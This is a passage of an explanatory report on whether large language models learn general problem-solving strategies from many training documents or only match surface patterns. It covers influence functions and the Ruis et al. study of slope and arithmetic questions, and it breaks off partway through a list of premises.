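# Strategy-level knowledge in large language models: what it means, who has found it, and how it is told from surface pattern matching

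## What strategy-level knowledge means

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous collection of documents to continue text. Its answer to a question about geometry or tax law is also a continuation. Researchers agree that such models absorb facts and phrasings from their training documents. Some also claim that a model learns general ways of solving problems by combining many documents that each show part of a method, and that it can then use the method on cases that none of them contains. Others think that most of what looks like method is a match to familiar wording.

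In this report, strategy-level knowledge means a way of solving problems or making decisions that a model can apply across a class of cases when the wording, numbers and setting change. It is not an established term. Researchers studying training data and trained models instead write about procedural knowledge (the term Ruis and colleagues used when they traced models' worked answers back to training documents), generalisable strategies, latent rules or strategy induction. These terms do not all mean the same thing.

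The term "strategy-level" appears in research on agents, which are language models that use software tools over many steps. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) describes strategy-level lessons, which are notes a model writes after a failed attempt to guide the next one. For instance, a model might note that a C program failed to compile because libraries were missing and that a Python version might work better. The paper contrasts these lessons with atomic facts, such as the location of a configuration file. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, has a category called strategy-based memory, which includes decision rules, workflows and broader patterns of reasoning. In both papers, the strategy is text outside the model that a person can read and correct. The disputed claim is that training leaves something comparable in the numbers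 that make up the network, where nobody can simply read it.

### How training works

A large language model treats text as a string of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. For any string, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the model again, generating text one token at a time. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes a user's question as a request for the words likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. On that description, "Neil Armstrong" after "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is the same kind of output as "little star" after "Twinkle twinkle".

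Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Software runs the model over a huge body of text and, at each position, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually follows. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the average penalty is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The penalty at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers in the network, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and researchers can compare them to see when an ability appears.

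The formula gives the same credit for the same prediction whether a network works out the slope or has stored the answer. Limited storage is still a reason to expect some methods to form. Whole-number coordinates from 0 to 99 allow a hundred million ordered pairs of points, and one short computation covers nearly all of them. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, suggest more generally that abstractions may emerge because they are useful compressions for a prediction problem. Simple shortcuts are useful compressions too, though. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, recalls an image classifier that correctly sorted horse pictures by a watermark that every horse picture in its training set happened to carry. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the problem did not show in its scores.

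Later stages of training change the pretrained model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and training raises the probability of answers like those that scored well. For mathematics, the score can simply be whether the final number is right. Reinforcement learning may teach the model a method, or it may only make the model use a method from pretraining more often, which makes it harder to tell where the method came from.

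A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Each written token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model that has written "15 − 3 = 12" can use the 12 when it comes to divide. Shanahan had already noted that telling a model to "think step by step" improves its results on reasoning tasks, and many newer models write long chains without the instruction. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Chain-of-Thought*, found that the quality of such chains was unstable and proposed that the model use what they call strategic knowledge to settle on a method before it generates the steps. This is close to what strategy-level knowledge means here, although Wang and colleagues obtain it by prompting and leave open how the method got into the model.

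### Five ways to the answer 4

The slope of a line is how far it rises for each unit it moves to the right. The line through the points (2, 3) and (5, 15) has a slope of 4. A model that prints 4 when asked for this slope may have reached the answer in at least five ways.

The model may be retrieving a stored answer. In that case, the exact question appeared in a training document, followed by 4, and the model reproduces the 4.

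The model may have matched a surface pattern, which is a regularity in wording, format, numbers or word frequency, even if the exact question never appeared in its training text. Suppose that worksheets in the training text ask for the slope of the line through (2, 3) and (4, 11), and of the line through (2, 3) and (6, 19). Both answers are 4. If a new question has the same format and the same first point, the model may answer 4 only because the question resembles the earlier ones.

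A heuristic, meaning a shortcut that is often right but does not compute what the task asks for, could also produce the answer. Here the second coordinate rises by somewhat more than ten while the first rises by about three, and textbook slopes are nearly always whole numbers, so 4 is a good guess. If the second point were (5, 14), the shortcut would still give 4, but the true slope would be 11/3, or about 3.67.

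The procedure gets both right. A procedure is a fixed sequence of steps that solves every case of one kind. Here the steps are to subtract the heights, subtract the horizontal positions, and divide the first difference by the second, which gives (15 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 12/3 = 4.

Finally, the model may have selected that procedure from several. If the question had given the same line as y = 4x − 5, the model would not have needed to subtract, because the slope is the number in front of the x. A curve would call for calculus. For the points (2, 3) and (2, 15), which lie on a vertical line, the formula would divide by zero, and the right answer is that the slope is undefined. A model that tells these situations apart, and uses the two-point formula where it fits, has knowledge that applies to more than one type of exercise.

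The same problem can be written about a taxi fare. The driver charges £3 for any ride up to 2 kilometres and a fixed price for each kilometre after that. A ride of 5 kilometres costs £15. The arithmetic is the same, (15 − 3)/(5 − 2), so each extra kilometre costs £4.

Retrieval no longer works, unless this puzzle was also in the training text. The worksheet pattern doesn't work either, because the bracketed pairs and the word "slope" are gone. A different surface pattern may replace it, since many taxi exercises just divide the fare by the distance, which gives £3. The procedure helps only if something triggers it, and a network could run the formula flawlessly whenever the word "slope" appears but never run it for a taxi. The ability to recognise a constant rate of change in an unfamiliar setting and pick the formula for it still works here.

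Changing only the setting doesn't rule out a heuristic. The numbers are the same and prices tend to be round, so a rough guess may still give 4. One of the numbers has to change as well. If the long ride costs £14, the right answer is £3.67, and a guess at a round number would be wrong.

| How the model gets its answer | Slope question | Taxi, £15 ride | Taxi, £14 ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 4 | nothing to retrieve | nothing to retrieve |
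| Surface pattern | 4 | perhaps £3 | perhaps £2.80 |
| Heuristic | 4 | perhaps £4 | perhaps £4, which is wrong |
| Procedure that only the word "slope" sets off | 4 | formula stays idle | formula stays idle |
| Selection of the procedure | 4 | £4 | £3.67 |

A model could pass everything in the bottom row without having a single method that covers both kinds of question. It might have learned one procedure from slope exercises and a separate, unconnected one from taxi exercises. How wide a class of cases a method must cover to count as a "strategy" is partly a matter of choice, and studies that report "generalisation" have defined that class very differently.

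If asked how it got 4, the model will very likely reply that it divided the rise by the run. This is its stated strategy, the method it describes. Its strategy in use is the method that best explains what it does over many cases. The two can differ because the same next-token process produces both the answer and the explanation, and textbooks often repeat the rise-over-run explanation. A model that had merely retrieved the 4 could still give that explanation perfectly. A model could also use a strategy it cannot state, just as people follow grammatical rules they could not explain.

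A chain of thought is harder to classify. Its steps influence the later tokens, so it can be part of how the model reaches its answer. It can also be plausible text written before an answer the model would have given anyway. Reading the chain isn't enough to tell which, so a researcher has to alter or remove steps and check whether the answer changes.

### Pattern matching and the stochastic parrot

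The distinctions among the five routes matter even if all five count as pattern matching. Zimmerman and colleagues write that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, then essentially everything in their paper is statistical pattern matching. But a label that covers every route can't distinguish them, so it is more useful to ask which patterns a model has learned and how widely each applies. For example, "the string (2, 3) tends to come before a 4" and "subtract, subtract, divide" are both patterns, but the first holds for a handful of worksheets and the second for every pair of points that has a slope. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), writing about linguistics, call a related way of dismissing language models the "String Statistics Strawman" and class it as a mistake.

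*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, 2021) is the best-known statement of the sceptical view. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as joining up pieces of language like those in its training data, guided by how likely they are to go together and "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning, because people tend to attribute meaning to text, so fluent output misleads them. The paper is mainly about risk: the cost of very large models, the biases hidden in their data, and the ease with which their text deceives people.

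The slogan has since taken on a broader sense, and people now apply it to models quite unlike the ones in that paper. Zimmerman and colleagues describe what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, which holds that relatively concrete regularities, such as "this symbol follows that symbol", can explain all of a model's behaviour, and that the model is therefore incapable of abstraction. This differs from the claim about meaning, and one can be true while the other is false. A pocket calculator subtracts and divides any numbers correctly without any understanding of what a taxi is. A language model could likewise lack all reference to meaning, as Bender and her co-authors say, and still contain the two-point formula. Evidence for strategy-level knowledge therefore counts against the strong hypothesis but has little bearing on the original claim about meaning.

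Good output can't settle the debate, because text can be plausible by resembling other text or by fitting what the prompt means, and most of the time it does both. Zimmerman and colleagues call this a construct-validity problem, meaning that a model can succeed on a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Their remedy is a set of tasks in invented languages, where following the instruction and following familiar wording lead to different answers. The £14 taxi ride is a small example of the same method.

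### When such behaviour counts as knowledge

Some philosophers would object to the word "knowledge". Shanahan argues that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. It may predict that "Burundi" is a likely word after "The country to the south of Rwanda is". He considers it a category mistake to confuse this with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, because the model has no contact with any reality against which to check its words. He does allow that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge in the sense that an encyclopaedia does, but people who say Wikipedia knew where Burundi is don't mean it literally.

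Comparing a language model to an encyclopaedia works better for facts than for methods. An encyclopaedia can contain the slope formula, but a reader has to use it to calculate a slope. If a language model does the calculation itself, it does more than contain the formula, whether or not one thinks it understands truth.

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, offer a term that fits this better. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities and distinguish from the "worldly" knowledge that people have. On their account, how much worldly knowledge a model can recover depends on how far its abilities draw on structured models of the world. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, resist attributing knowledge to language models at all, partly because, they argue, doing so treats the models as agents when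 they are only models. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises a third doubt, which Collins and Thorne raised the same year. They hold that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using shared knowledge that forms when small groups of experts talk. They also hold that language models cannot currently access this knowledge, and that much of the models' apparent progress reflects people writing such talk down. If that is right, training on text cannot teach a model strategies that nobody has written down, though it could still teach the use of slopes, which school textbooks explain.

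We can decide whether a model has a method without settling most of this, but we do need to settle whether ability is enough for knowledge. Two systems could give identical answers to every slope question anyone has tried, even though one stores a separate answer for each pair of points and the other subtracts and divides. Under an ability-based definition they know the same thing, but most people would say that only the second understands what a slope is.

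We can tell the two systems apart by tampering with them, but not by comparing their answers. If we overwrite the first system's entry for (2, 3) and (5, 15), only that answer changes. If we alter the second system so that each subtraction comes out one too high, the same question gives 13/4 instead of 4, and other answers go wrong by the same rule, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet. (Lines of slope 1 are unaffected, because adding one to two equal numbers leaves them equal.) The shared error shows that a single internal cause produces all the second system's answers.

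Philosophers had this problem before there were language models. Chomsky explained human speech by rules that speakers follow without being able to state them, and Quine asked in 1970 how anyone could tell which of several sets of rules, all of which fit the behaviour, is really guiding it. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies gave an answer that Budding now applies to language models. Davies distinguishes three cases. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is written down inside it and the system looks it up. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule, whatever produces them. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils, and its conformity does not show which of them, if either, is at work inside. Tacit knowledge lies in between. Nothing inside the system states the rule, but some structure inside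 does the causal work that the rule describes. Davies sets three conditions for it:

- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs stand for something, as "the slope through these points" and "4" do.
- Causal systematicity: where a group of inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one common mechanism inside the system produces all of them.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs that belong together share some property that engages the common mechanism. "Syntactic" refers here to the physical form of the input, and has nothing to do with grammar.

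Causal systematicity is the main condition, and of the two imaginary systems only the one that subtracts and divides meets it for slopes.

Davies himself concluded that neural networks with distributed representations, which represent each word as a pattern across many units, do not qualify because they lack the required syntactic structure. The word "coffee" produces slightly different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there is no single property that all coffee inputs share, and without one nothing ensures that they go through the same mechanism. Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Current language models are transformers, a network design whose first layer turns each token into a list of numbers, and tokens with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough, because it can steer related inputs into the same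 pathway.

Budding's evidence that this happens comes from a 2022 experiment on facts by Meng and colleagues. They took a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris" and corrupted its internal activity until it lost the answer. Then they restored the activity piece by piece and found that the pieces important for bringing the answer back were in the middle layers. Next they rewrote the parameters there so that the model would put the tower in Rome, and tried other phrasings. The change mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as we would expect if they had altered a common cause. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. Both results were imperfect, and the model, GPT-J, was an early one.

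The most damaging objection comes from a 2023 replication by Hase and colleagues, which Budding reports herself. They found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the place the tracing had picked out. If someone can overwrite a fact almost anywhere, a successful overwrite shows that the edit was strong enough to change the output, but it is little evidence of where the fact had been or whether one cause lay behind it. Budding answers that the common cause may be spread over several layers and that the tracing may have caught only part of it. This could be true, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because failing to find the cause in any one place would then be weak evidence against it. A separate objection concerns the word "knowledge", because tacit states of this kind need not involve concepts or beliefs. Budding sets that dispute aside, and it matters less here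 because establishing the mechanism would not settle it.

Meng and colleagues tested one fact under many phrasings, but evidence for a strategy would have to show one method working across many facts. Budding's relaxed condition also helps least when problems that call for the same strategy are worded very differently, which is when it is needed most. For example, "the slope through two points" and "the price of each extra kilometre" share almost no words, so word similarity will not bring them together. If both reach a common mechanism, deeper layers must have built the similarity between them, and researchers need to show that this happened. Budding's thesis, *What do language models know when they know language*, takes up part of this task by using targeted interventions to look for common causes.

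### Four tests

The definition and the two imaginary systems suggest four things to check in any study that claims to have found strategy-level knowledge.

Generality is about how wide a range of cases the model can handle. A model with the two-point formula should handle points that no training document plausibly contains, such as pairs of seven-digit coordinates, and its mistakes should look like slips in long arithmetic. It should also answer correctly when a shortcut and the formula disagree, as they do for (5, 14). If its accuracy depends on how often particular numbers occur in the training text, it lacks generality.

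To test for independence of surface, the researcher keeps the problem fixed and changes the wording, setting and format, perhaps adding an irrelevant detail or two. The taxi example is a test of this kind. Surface independence is easy to confuse with generality, but a model can pass a test of one and fail a test of the other. One model might handle any coordinates but only in the worksheet format, while another might handle taxis and phone bills but only when the numbers are small and familiar.

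To establish that a model causally uses a method, a researcher has to change a component or pattern of activity inside the model and show that its answers across the class of problems change together, in the way the method predicts, while unrelated answers stay the same. Finding a trace of the method in the network's activity is not enough, because a network can contain information that does not affect its output.

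The last test, origin in many documents, concerns which training documents contributed to an answer. One tool for it is the influence score, an estimate of how much a single training document raised or lowered the probability of a given output. Small influences from many documents with worked examples of other slopes support the claim of strategy-level knowledge, while large influences from a few documents that contain the answer point to retrieval. However, having many sources is not enough by itself. A model may learn from one document that a woman was born in Bergen and from another that Bergen is in Norway, and then call her Norwegian-born. This is an association across data, which links items from different documents when no single document states the whole, and it need not involve any general method.

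Origin also differs from the other tests because a model could fail it and still have strategy-level knowledge. Suppose a model had learned the slope formula from one textbook page and could apply it to taxis, phone bills and seven-digit coordinates, using a single mechanism for all the answers. It would meet the definition above, but the claim that it learned the strategy by combining many documents would be false.

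## Procedures drawn from many documents

In November 2024, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues made the first direct claim that a language model learns to reason by combining methods from many documents. Their paper, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced the worked answers of two models back to pretraining documents and argued that the models had learned procedures from them. It appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2025.

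In a blog post about the study, Ruis recalls expecting a different result when the project began. Many researchers, Ruis included, suspected that a model doing a sum in several steps retrieves the answer to each step from memory and strings the answers together. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues point out in the post that most of the work behind this suspicion did not look at the training data.

Researchers usually rule out stored answers by keeping the test questions out of the training data, but nobody can guarantee this when the data contain trillions of tokens of web text. Ruis and colleagues therefore looked for the documents that had made a given answer more probable.

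### From retraining to an influence score

Ideally, a researcher would remove one document from the training set, retrain the model from scratch and compare the two models. If the document is a worksheet on slopes, and the retrained model gives a lower probability to "the slope is 4", then the worksheet contributed to that answer. To test five million documents this way, the researcher would have to pretrain the model five million times.

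Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation. They come from statistics, where Hampel introduced the idea in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. Pretraining looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ over $N$ documents as small as possible, where the loss is the penalty for poor predictions. If one document $x$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the best parameters become

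$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(x_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,L(x,\theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to $1/N$ is equivalent to adding a copy of $x$, and to $-1/N$, removing one. Finding the new minimum for every document would take as much computation as retraining. Researchers instead calculate how fast $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$ changes at $\epsilon = 0$ and assume that this rate stays constant.

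For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, chosen to minimize its average squared distance from 99 measurements. The best value is their mean, say 10. If we add a measurement of 20, the exact new mean is 10.1, and the influence calculation gives 10 + (20 − 10)/99, or about 10.101. The approximation is good because one measurement among a hundred changes the mean little.

With a language model, we want to know the effect on the probability of an answer, and the parameters are only a means to that. The influence of document $x$ on an answer is

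$$I_f(x)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta^\star).$$

- $\theta^\star$ stands for the parameters of the trained model.
- $f(\theta)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, or completion, after the question.
- $\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)$ is the gradient of $f$, a list with one number per parameter. Each number is the rate at which $f$ rises as that parameter increases. The symbol $\top$ turns the list on its side so that it can multiply another list.
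- $\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta^\star)$ is the same kind of list for the loss on document $x$.
- $H$, the Hessian, is a square table of second derivatives of the average loss over all the training documents. It records how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient on the right points in the direction that increases the loss on the document. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ gives the resulting change in the parameters, which is smaller for those that the rest of the training data constrain more tightly. Multiplying by the gradient on the left then gives the effect of this change on the answer. A positive result means the document made the answer more probable.

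Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible for language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Before that, the largest networks it had been applied to had 300 million. The derivation assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, which large networks never do, so Grosse and colleagues used a modified Hessian. The resulting score estimates something slightly different, namely how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit the document a little better while keeping its parameters and predictions close to what they were. They expected this to miss abrupt reorganisations of a network during training.

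The other obstacle was size. For 7 billion parameters, the full Hessian has 49 billion billion entries. EK-FAC, short for Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, is a compressed version of it that someone can actually invert. It takes three steps:

1. Treat the layers of the network as independent, and set to zero every entry that links parameters in different layers. What remains is one block per layer.
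2. Replace each block with two much smaller tables, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to two million. An operation called the Kronecker product combines the two tables into an approximation of the block, and to invert the block one only has to invert the two tables.
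3. Correct the result. The two tables determine a set of directions in which the parameters can move. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvature along each one from sampled text.

Grosse and colleagues applied this only to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. They held fixed the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. When they left out the curvature correction and multiplied the two gradients directly, the top-ranked passages had no noticeable relationship to the question.

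A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the document would raise the answer's log-probability by 1, and so multiply its probability by $e$, about 2.72. Long answers can get larger scores just because they contain more tokens. To compare answers of different lengths, Ruis and colleagues divide each score by the answer's information content, $-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})$, measured in nats. An answer of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, contains about 4.2 nats, and one of 10 such tokens contains about 1.05. A document that raises the first answer's log-probability by 0.42 and the second's by 0.105 scores 0.1 per nat for both.

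The researchers also checked the influence scores by retraining on a small scale. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that calls for some counting and arithmetic, and ranked the examples by their influence on 50 test questions. When they removed the 2,000 top-ranked examples and fine-tuned again, the model answered 38 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 57 per cent when they removed 2,000 examples at random. This is good evidence that the scores pick out documents that affect accuracy, at least in fine-tuning. The same test on pretraining data would have taken an extremely large amount of compute.

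### What Grosse and colleagues found

Grosse and colleagues had already used the scores to study what kind of text influences a model's output. They compared four models, the smallest with 810 million parameters, and searched at least 10 million passages for most experiments. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage reached 1 for any of the eight questions whose scores they plotted. The answers contained far more than one nat of information, so they concluded that many passages had combined to produce each answer. Some passages still contributed much more than others. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of all positive influence, depending on the question.

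Larger models drew on text with a less superficial connection to the question. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. For the smallest model, one of the top passages came from a court case about a lift accident and contained the word "clips". For the largest, the top passage solved a trigonometry problem and the second added up how many friends each of four girls had.

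In another test, Grosse and colleagues used code for binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. They replaced the informative names in the code with single letters. For the smallest model, the passage they show repeats the letters A, B and C. For the largest model, a binary search in a different programming language, with its ordinary names, ranked near the top. Matching names cannot explain this result, but the two programs still share the outline of a loop with comparisons in it, so the test does not completely separate method from surface.

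However, a training passage's influence fell almost to zero when the phrases related to the answer came before the phrases related to the question. The models evidently learned different things from a passage depending on the order of its phrases.

### The questions and the documents

Grosse and colleagues had looked at sums, facts, code and role play together. Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with worked sums. A model without tools must retrieve facts to name the world's tallest mountain and give its height, so the influences on its answer show what retrieval looks like. If the influences on worked sums look the same, the model probably retrieves those answers too. The comparison shows whether answers depend on a few large influences or many small ones, and whether different questions draw on the same documents. Retrieval should draw on different documents for each question,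 while a general method should draw on much the same documents for every question that calls for it.

Cohere trained both models, a 7-billion-parameter (7B) and a 35-billion-parameter (35B) version from its Command R series, on the same data. Each model received 40 factual questions, half of which it answered correctly, and 40 reasoning questions, 20 on each of two tasks.

| Task | Example | Model | Limits on the numbers |
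|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | (7 − 4) × 7 | 7B | numbers from 0 to 20, positive answers |
| Slope between two points | (93, 28) and (74, 47) | both | coordinates from 0 to 100 |
| Linear equation | 5x + 21 = 91 | 35B | numbers from 0 to 100, positive x |

None of the answers was a fraction. The tasks had to be this easy because Ruis and colleagues wanted a model to do them reliably, which they defined as getting at least 80 of 100 trial questions right. The instruction "Think step-by-step" followed each reasoning question, and the influence scores cover the whole worked answer, not only the final number.

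Scoring every document for a single question takes about as much computing as pretraining itself. Ruis and colleagues therefore sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, taking six from every batch the models had seen in training. They calculated each document's gradient once and compared it with the stored gradients for all the questions, which limited how many questions they could use. With 20 control questions per model included, they produced 200 rankings of the 5 million documents, or a billion scores. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* describes a different technique that can search more than 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model without sampling, but Ruis and colleagues did not have results on that scale.

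### Documents that help many questions

Their first finding is that a document's influence on one reasoning question predicts its influence on others of the same type. They measure this with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two lists of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. An invented example with four documents shows what the correlation measures.

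| | Slope question 1 | Slope question 2 | Factual question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Document B | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Document C | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Document D | −1 | −1 | 0 |

For two lists of scores $a$ and $b$, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

Every column in the table has an average of 1. Subtracting it leaves (2, 1, −1, −2) for the first slope question, (1, 2, −1, −2) for the second and (1, −2, 2, −1) for the factual one. The squares in each list add up to 10, so the denominator of each correlation is 10. For the two slope questions, the products are 2, 2, 1 and 4, which add up to 9, so the correlation is 0.9. For the first slope question and the factual one, the products are 2, −2, −2 and 2, which add up to 0. The correlation is therefore 0 even though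 document A helps with both questions, because it depends on the pattern across all the documents.

Ruis and colleagues calculated this correlation for every pair of questions, using 5 million documents instead of four. For the 7B model, it averaged 0.32 among the slope questions and 0.06 among the factual questions. The 35B model's average among the factual questions was 0.03. Some pairs of reasoning questions had much higher correlations, up to 0.96. The 35B model's answers to two slope questions, one on the points (94, 62) and (95, 19) and the other on (90, 20) and (94, 64), correlated at 0.89. In both answers, the model wrote out the formula, inserted the coordinates, subtracted and divided, and only the numbers differ.

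One would expect this if the models learn from certain documents how to find a slope, whatever the coordinates. The pattern held for arithmetic and for slopes in both models. It was weak for linear equations, where the average correlation was 0.16, and the paper attributes most of that correlation to superficial similarities between the questions. Control questions that resembled the reasoning questions but required no reasoning mostly showed no correlation.

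Document influence also generally did not correlate between different tasks. The documents that helped the 35B model with slopes were mostly not the ones that helped it with linear equations, even though solving 5x + 21 = 91 also takes a subtraction followed by a division. The correlations within each task therefore suggest narrow procedures, each tied to one kind of exercise. The influences also differed almost completely between the two models. For the 36 questions that both received, the average correlation between the 7B and 35B scores was 0.02, although the models had trained on the same data.

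The second finding is that, per nat of answer, documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, at every depth of the ranking. Total influence also varied less between reasoning questions than between factual ones. Ruis and colleagues attribute the difference to chance in which documents were sampled. If a factual answer depends on a few specific documents, its scores will be high only if the sample contains them. If a reasoning answer depends on a large, general supply of documents, any sample will contain some of them. Both differences were more pronounced in the larger model.

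Unexpectedly, the top documents in the 35B model accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. For example, if the top document contributed 3 of a total influence of 20 for a reasoning question, and 10 of 100 for a factual one, the reasoning document would have less influence in absolute terms but a larger share, 15 per cent against 10. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times before it remembers it, which would spread the influence over many copies. They also allow that the difference may be noise. Either way, the evidence that each document has little influence on reasoning is stronger than the evidence that the influence is spread evenly.

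### Answers and methods in the top documents

To test for retrieval more directly, Ruis and colleagues looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01 per cent. They checked keyword matches in the first 100 by hand, gave all 500 to Command R+, a larger Cohere model, and checked the hits it reported. For reasoning questions, they counted an answer as present even if its steps were in separate documents.

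| | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35B model | 30% | 0% |

According to the post by Ruis and colleagues, these percentages cover only the questions that the model answered correctly. The 7.4 per cent is two questions. The two models' factual results are not comparable, because the 35B model was asked more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

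For the question about the tallest mountain, the answer was in the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7. The top one was a list of trivia questions that included almost the same question, with the height of Mount Everest in feet, which makes this a plain case of retrieval. One of the two reasoning hits looks less like retrieval. The second-ranked document for (5 − 3) × 12 was a worksheet on the order of operations that happened to include the step from 5 − 3 to 2. But the same worksheet was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, most of which didn't need that subtraction, so its explanation of brackets probably mattered more.

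The answers to reasoning steps could be missing from the top 500 because they were not in the sample. Ruis and colleagues therefore searched part of the wider sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found the answer to at least one step in a document outside the top 500. For instance, one document contained 5 + 4 = 9 but ranked 2,140th for the question (5 + 4) × 2. For slopes and linear equations, they found answers to only three steps. The evidence that the models make little use of available answers therefore comes mainly from arithmetic.

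The fourth finding, on what the influential documents contain, is the better evidence for slopes. Documents that show how to calculate a slope in code or mathematical notation appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B. Ruis and colleagues identified 20 such documents by hand, 7 with code and 13 with equations. For the 35B model, just 8 documents accounted for 51 appearances.

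One document was a JavaScript function that takes the coordinates of two points and returns the equation of the line through them. It checks whether the line is vertical and, if not, applies the two-point formula. Another was a multiple-choice question with the slope formula among the options. Neither document contains the answer to any of the 20 questions, but a reader could work out all of them from either one.

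Command R+ also classified the top 500 documents for every reasoning question. For arithmetic, the most frequent specific label was similar operations on other numbers, such as much larger or smaller ones. For slopes, it was similar arithmetic on similar numbers, which applied to about three quarters of the question-document pairs with the 7B model. But for linear equations, the most common label by far was mathematics that contains linear equations without solving them. This fits poorly with the idea that documents teach a procedure by demonstrating it, and it agrees with the weak correlations for that task.

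The fifth finding is about where the influential documents came from. For the 7B model's reasoning questions, StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with much programming content, appeared in the top 50 documents 50 times as often as expected from random draws from the training data. For the 35B, it appeared 62 times as often. Other code was about twice as common as expected in the top 5,000 to 50,000 documents for reasoning questions, but only half as common as expected for factual questions. Wikipedia was 5 or 6 times as common as expected in the top 50 for factual questions. A collection of mathematics and trivia ranked high for both types of question.

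Code and StackExchange were just as over-represented among the documents with the most negative influence as among those with the most positive. Code therefore strongly affects worked answers in both directions. Ruis and colleagues leave open which code helps and whether code could teach a model several types of reasoning at once.

### What the study claims

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to these problems resembles a generalisable strategy rather than retrieval, combining procedural knowledge from documents that use a similar form of reasoning. They suggest that developers may not need training data that cover every case of a problem, and that data demonstrating procedures for many different kinds of problem could work better.

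In this conclusion, "strategy" refers only to a procedure that works for different numbers within the same mathematical task. They report in their post that they found no evidence of models generalising from one type of reasoning to another. Every slope question also used the word "slope" and asked for the line through two points, so no model had to recognise that a problem about taxi fares calls for the same formula.

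Ruis and colleagues claim that it appears possible, in principle, for a model to produce worked answers by combining information from procedurally related documents. They describe their results as evidence for this, not proof. They expressly do not claim that models never retrieve their reasoning, and they expect a model to memorise answers that occur often enough in its training data. Nor do they dismiss the problem of contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, or deny that models' reasoning is brittle and depends on the statistics of the pretraining text.

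## Whether shared influence shows a shared procedure

An influence score links one document to one answer, and it contains no information about methods. Getting from such scores to the conclusion that a model learned a general strategy from many documents takes four premises:

1. The scores predict what would happen to an answer if someone removed documents from the training data.
2. When the same documents influence two answers, the reason is that the answers use the same method, not that they look alike on the page.
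3. If an answer is missing from the most influential documents, the model did not retrieve it.
4. The method covers a wide enough class of problems to count as a strategy.

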